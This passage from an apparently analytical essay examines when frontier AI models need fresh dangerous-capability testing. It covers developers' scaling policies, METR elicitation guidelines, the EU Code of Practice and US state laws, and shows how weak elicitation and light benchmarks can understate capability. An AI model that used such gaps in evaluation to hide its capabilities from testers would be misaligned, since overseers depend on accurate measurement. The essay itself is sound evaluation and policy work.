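| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | more than 2 times | a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation |

Anthropic explained in its 2024 policy that it used calendar time for fine-tuning because it had no better measure of how much fine-tuning added. Calendar time is reasonable for scheduling tests but is a poor measure of risk. A week of tuning on worked solutions to hard problems might add far more ability than six months of small refinements. Between tests, these rules rely on premise 3, that tuning adds little new ability. The testing period also covers only the developer's own progress, so a new one doesn't begin when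 an outsider finds a better method for weights that are already public.

Anthropic's 2023 policy also included a safety margin. The company aimed to design its tests so that a model would trigger them before it became dangerous, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute. It tested after every fourfold increase, so a model just below the warning level could gain fourfold effective compute before the next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5. This margin could not be calculated for fine-tuning, because nobody knew how many months of tuning equalled a fourfold increase in compute.

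Barnett and Thiergart criticise the assumption behind such buffers, which is that weaker warning abilities will appear far enough ahead of dangerous ones to allow at least one more test. The gap may be narrower than expected, or both kinds of ability may appear together. Better elicitation could make them appear together without more compute, by improving a model's results on the warning tasks and the dangerous ones at once.

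Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced the fixed triggers with periodic Risk Reports. In these reports, Anthropic assesses its AI systems together instead of one release at a time, and weighs their capabilities against the protections in place. System cards for new models refer to the latest report. The Opus 5.5 card, for example, cites the August 2026 report for the overall judgement that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low.

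This lets the company consider a model's safeguards, internal uses and relation to other models in one argument, but it replaces a number that outsiders could check with a judgement that a new model doesn't change the argument. That judgement relies on premises 2 and 3. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its misalignment analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

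Thresholds can also change between reports, and raising one widens the safety margin without making any model safer. The August report lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects to an earlier revision of the weapons threshold. The threshold had covered models that could significantly help people who pose a threat, but after the revision a model had to substitute for scarce human experts, which is harder. He notes that Anthropic describes this change as a revision in its policy but as a clarification in the system card.

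OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to smaller updates or distilled models if they turn out to be unexpectedly more capable. It sets no compute interval for new assessments. It also applies when OpenAI enables fine-tuning on an existing model or releases its weights, if the old assessment no longer reasonably fits. This provision on access is one of the better features in these policies, because wider access lets people make more versions of a model even if the developer's own version stays the same.

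For open-weight models, the framework suggests including fine-tuning in the evaluation to match what an attacker is expected to do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. For other releases, it calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolds and the highest-capability settings. It treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability. The clause on smaller updates is weaker because it applies only after someone notices an unexpected increase in capability. Until then, the developer relies on premise 2.

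Google DeepMind's more recent framework documents also call for another risk assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. They describe alert thresholds set low enough to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level, and evaluators try to give the model the tools that people will probably use with it. The reassessment rule depends on premise 1, because a developer who measures the later version badly won't see that it has improved. It also depends on premise 2 for versions that other people make.

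METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines describe a way to estimate part of the margin. An evaluator reads the failed attempts and separates real failures from spurious ones, meaning those that a modest amount of further work could probably fix. Refusals and badly formatted commands are usually spurious, while a failure to understand the problem is probably real.

Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and 30 of the 80 failures are spurious. If those 30 attempts, once repaired, would succeed at the same rate as the other 70, the corrected score is 20 out of 70, or 29 per cent. If all 30 would succeed, the score is 50 per cent. With a danger threshold of 40 per cent, the model is below the threshold under the first assumption and above it under the second.

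The method uses premises 1 and 4, because the evaluator has to judge what other people could fix. That can be hard to judge. For example, gpt-oss tended to give up too early, which looked fixable, but OpenAI's extra training barely improved its scores.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. Providers can show that they meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta declined.

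The Code requires evaluators to reduce the risk of underestimating a model, through methods such as fine-tuning, and to at least match the elicitation that the relevant attackers could manage. Providers must also leave a safety margin, whose size the Code does not specify, for weak elicitation and for capabilities that improve after the assessment. Providers therefore have to test premises 1 and 4 instead of assuming them, at least for attackers whose skill they can estimate.

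A lighter treatment is possible if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In outline, three conditions apply:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The provider knows of no differences in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that would increase the risk.

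The provider may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must know the reference model well, and that model must have either gone through the full assessment or reached the market before the Code appeared. This last requirement helps prevent a long chain of models in which each is slightly more capable than the last and nobody compares the later ones with the first.

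If a model qualifies, its provider can, among other things, skip the independent evaluation that the Code otherwise expects. The reasoning assumes that light benchmarks reveal what the new model can do (premise 1) and that models with similar scores are about equally dangerous after further tuning (premise 2). Premise 2 is risky if the provider deliberately left some skill untrained, as Anthropic did with cyber tasks for Opus 5.

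Condition 2 is also hard to satisfy statistically. Suppose both models answer about half of a benchmark's questions correctly. With 200 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 10 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,800 questions. Asking both models the same questions narrows the margin, because some of the random variation cancels out, but few tests of dangerous skills have even 200 questions. The Code does tell providers to allow a wide enough margin for this uncertainty.

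The Code also lists events that can make an old assessment out of date. They include further fine-tuning, new tools and more computing during use, if any of these materially changes what the model can do. Better evaluation methods can have the same effect even if the model hasn't changed. Under guidelines that the European Commission published the same month, a provider's own later training counts as part of the life of the same model, so the provider's duties continue even if it gives a tuned version a new name.

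Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If they can't find out how much compute that was, a fixed threshold applies instead.

That test relies heavily on premise 3. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. Pre-training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens then takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a modifier would become a provider at a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. Tuning the same model on 1,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each, with five passes through the data, takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/200,000 of that threshold. Yet datasets of about that size, or much smaller, were enough for large gains in several of the experiments described earlier.

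The Commission had practical reasons for setting such a high threshold. With a lower one, a hospital that tuned an open model on its own notes might have to assess the risk of biological weapons. But the high threshold means that most tuned versions have no provider of their own with a duty to test them, so the original provider has to anticipate them. It can do this reasonably well when the tuning happens through a service it monitors, but much less well when it has published the weights.

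### Laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model, so a company cannot stay below the limit by dividing its training into stages.

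A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law sets no threshold for how large a modification must be to count as substantial, but these large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide.

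A company could define a substantial modification by the amount of compute used, by changes in test scores or by the kind of training. A compute rule would rely on premise 3, and a test-score rule would rely on premises 1 and 2. Because the company has to publish its rule, outsiders can at least see which assumption it made and later compare the rule with what the company did. The law doesn't require a developer to tune a model for dangerous tasks before calling a modification small.

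The duties also apply to few outsiders. Someone who tunes an open frontier model might count as a frontier developer, because the law adds later training to the original total. But an individual or small firm would almost never have enough revenue to trigger the heavier duties, and would have little reason to announce a version made to cause harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Distillation produced the largest gains in the reasoning experiments described earlier, so this clause addressed a weakness in premise 3, though only for expensive projects. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. As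 in California, much depends on the developer's own judgement about which later versions differ enough to need a new account.

### When old results are good enough

Developers and evaluators don't have time to fully test every version. If a company updated a model every month and an outside evaluator needed 10 business days for each version, the evaluator would spend 120 days a year, almost half of all working days, on that one model. Experts in virology and software security are scarce, and testing trivial updates leaves them less time to test a new model with serious abilities.

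Many changes to a model are small. Repeated runs of the same tuning recipe usually score about the same, and an update that fixes the tone of a chatbot's answers is unlikely to teach it virology. More testing can also do harm if it delays an update that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably, because the less reliable version stays in use in the meantime.

It is hard to know in advance which changes are small. CSIS recommends that government agencies which buy frontier models require reassessment after "material changes in model performance", but someone has to measure performance to find out whether it has changed. A light test designed to save money may not cover the ability that changed, as with the legally tuned Qwen model's loss in other languages. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing light tests close to the dangerous task, but those tests have the fewest questions.

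Reusing old test results is most defensible for a closed model when only the safeguards around the model have changed, since the developer still has the same weights. It is also reasonable after light tuning if the old score was far below the threshold and a quick test on the dangerous task finds no increase. Near a threshold, a quick test can settle little. In the Mythos Preview comparison, ten attempts were too few to distinguish a rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent.

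The effort of testing is easier to justify when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because it can't recall them. Later tests can also take less effort, because the developer can reuse the tasks and training examples from one worst-case test to tune the next version. Experts can then spend their time checking whether the old tasks are still hard enough.
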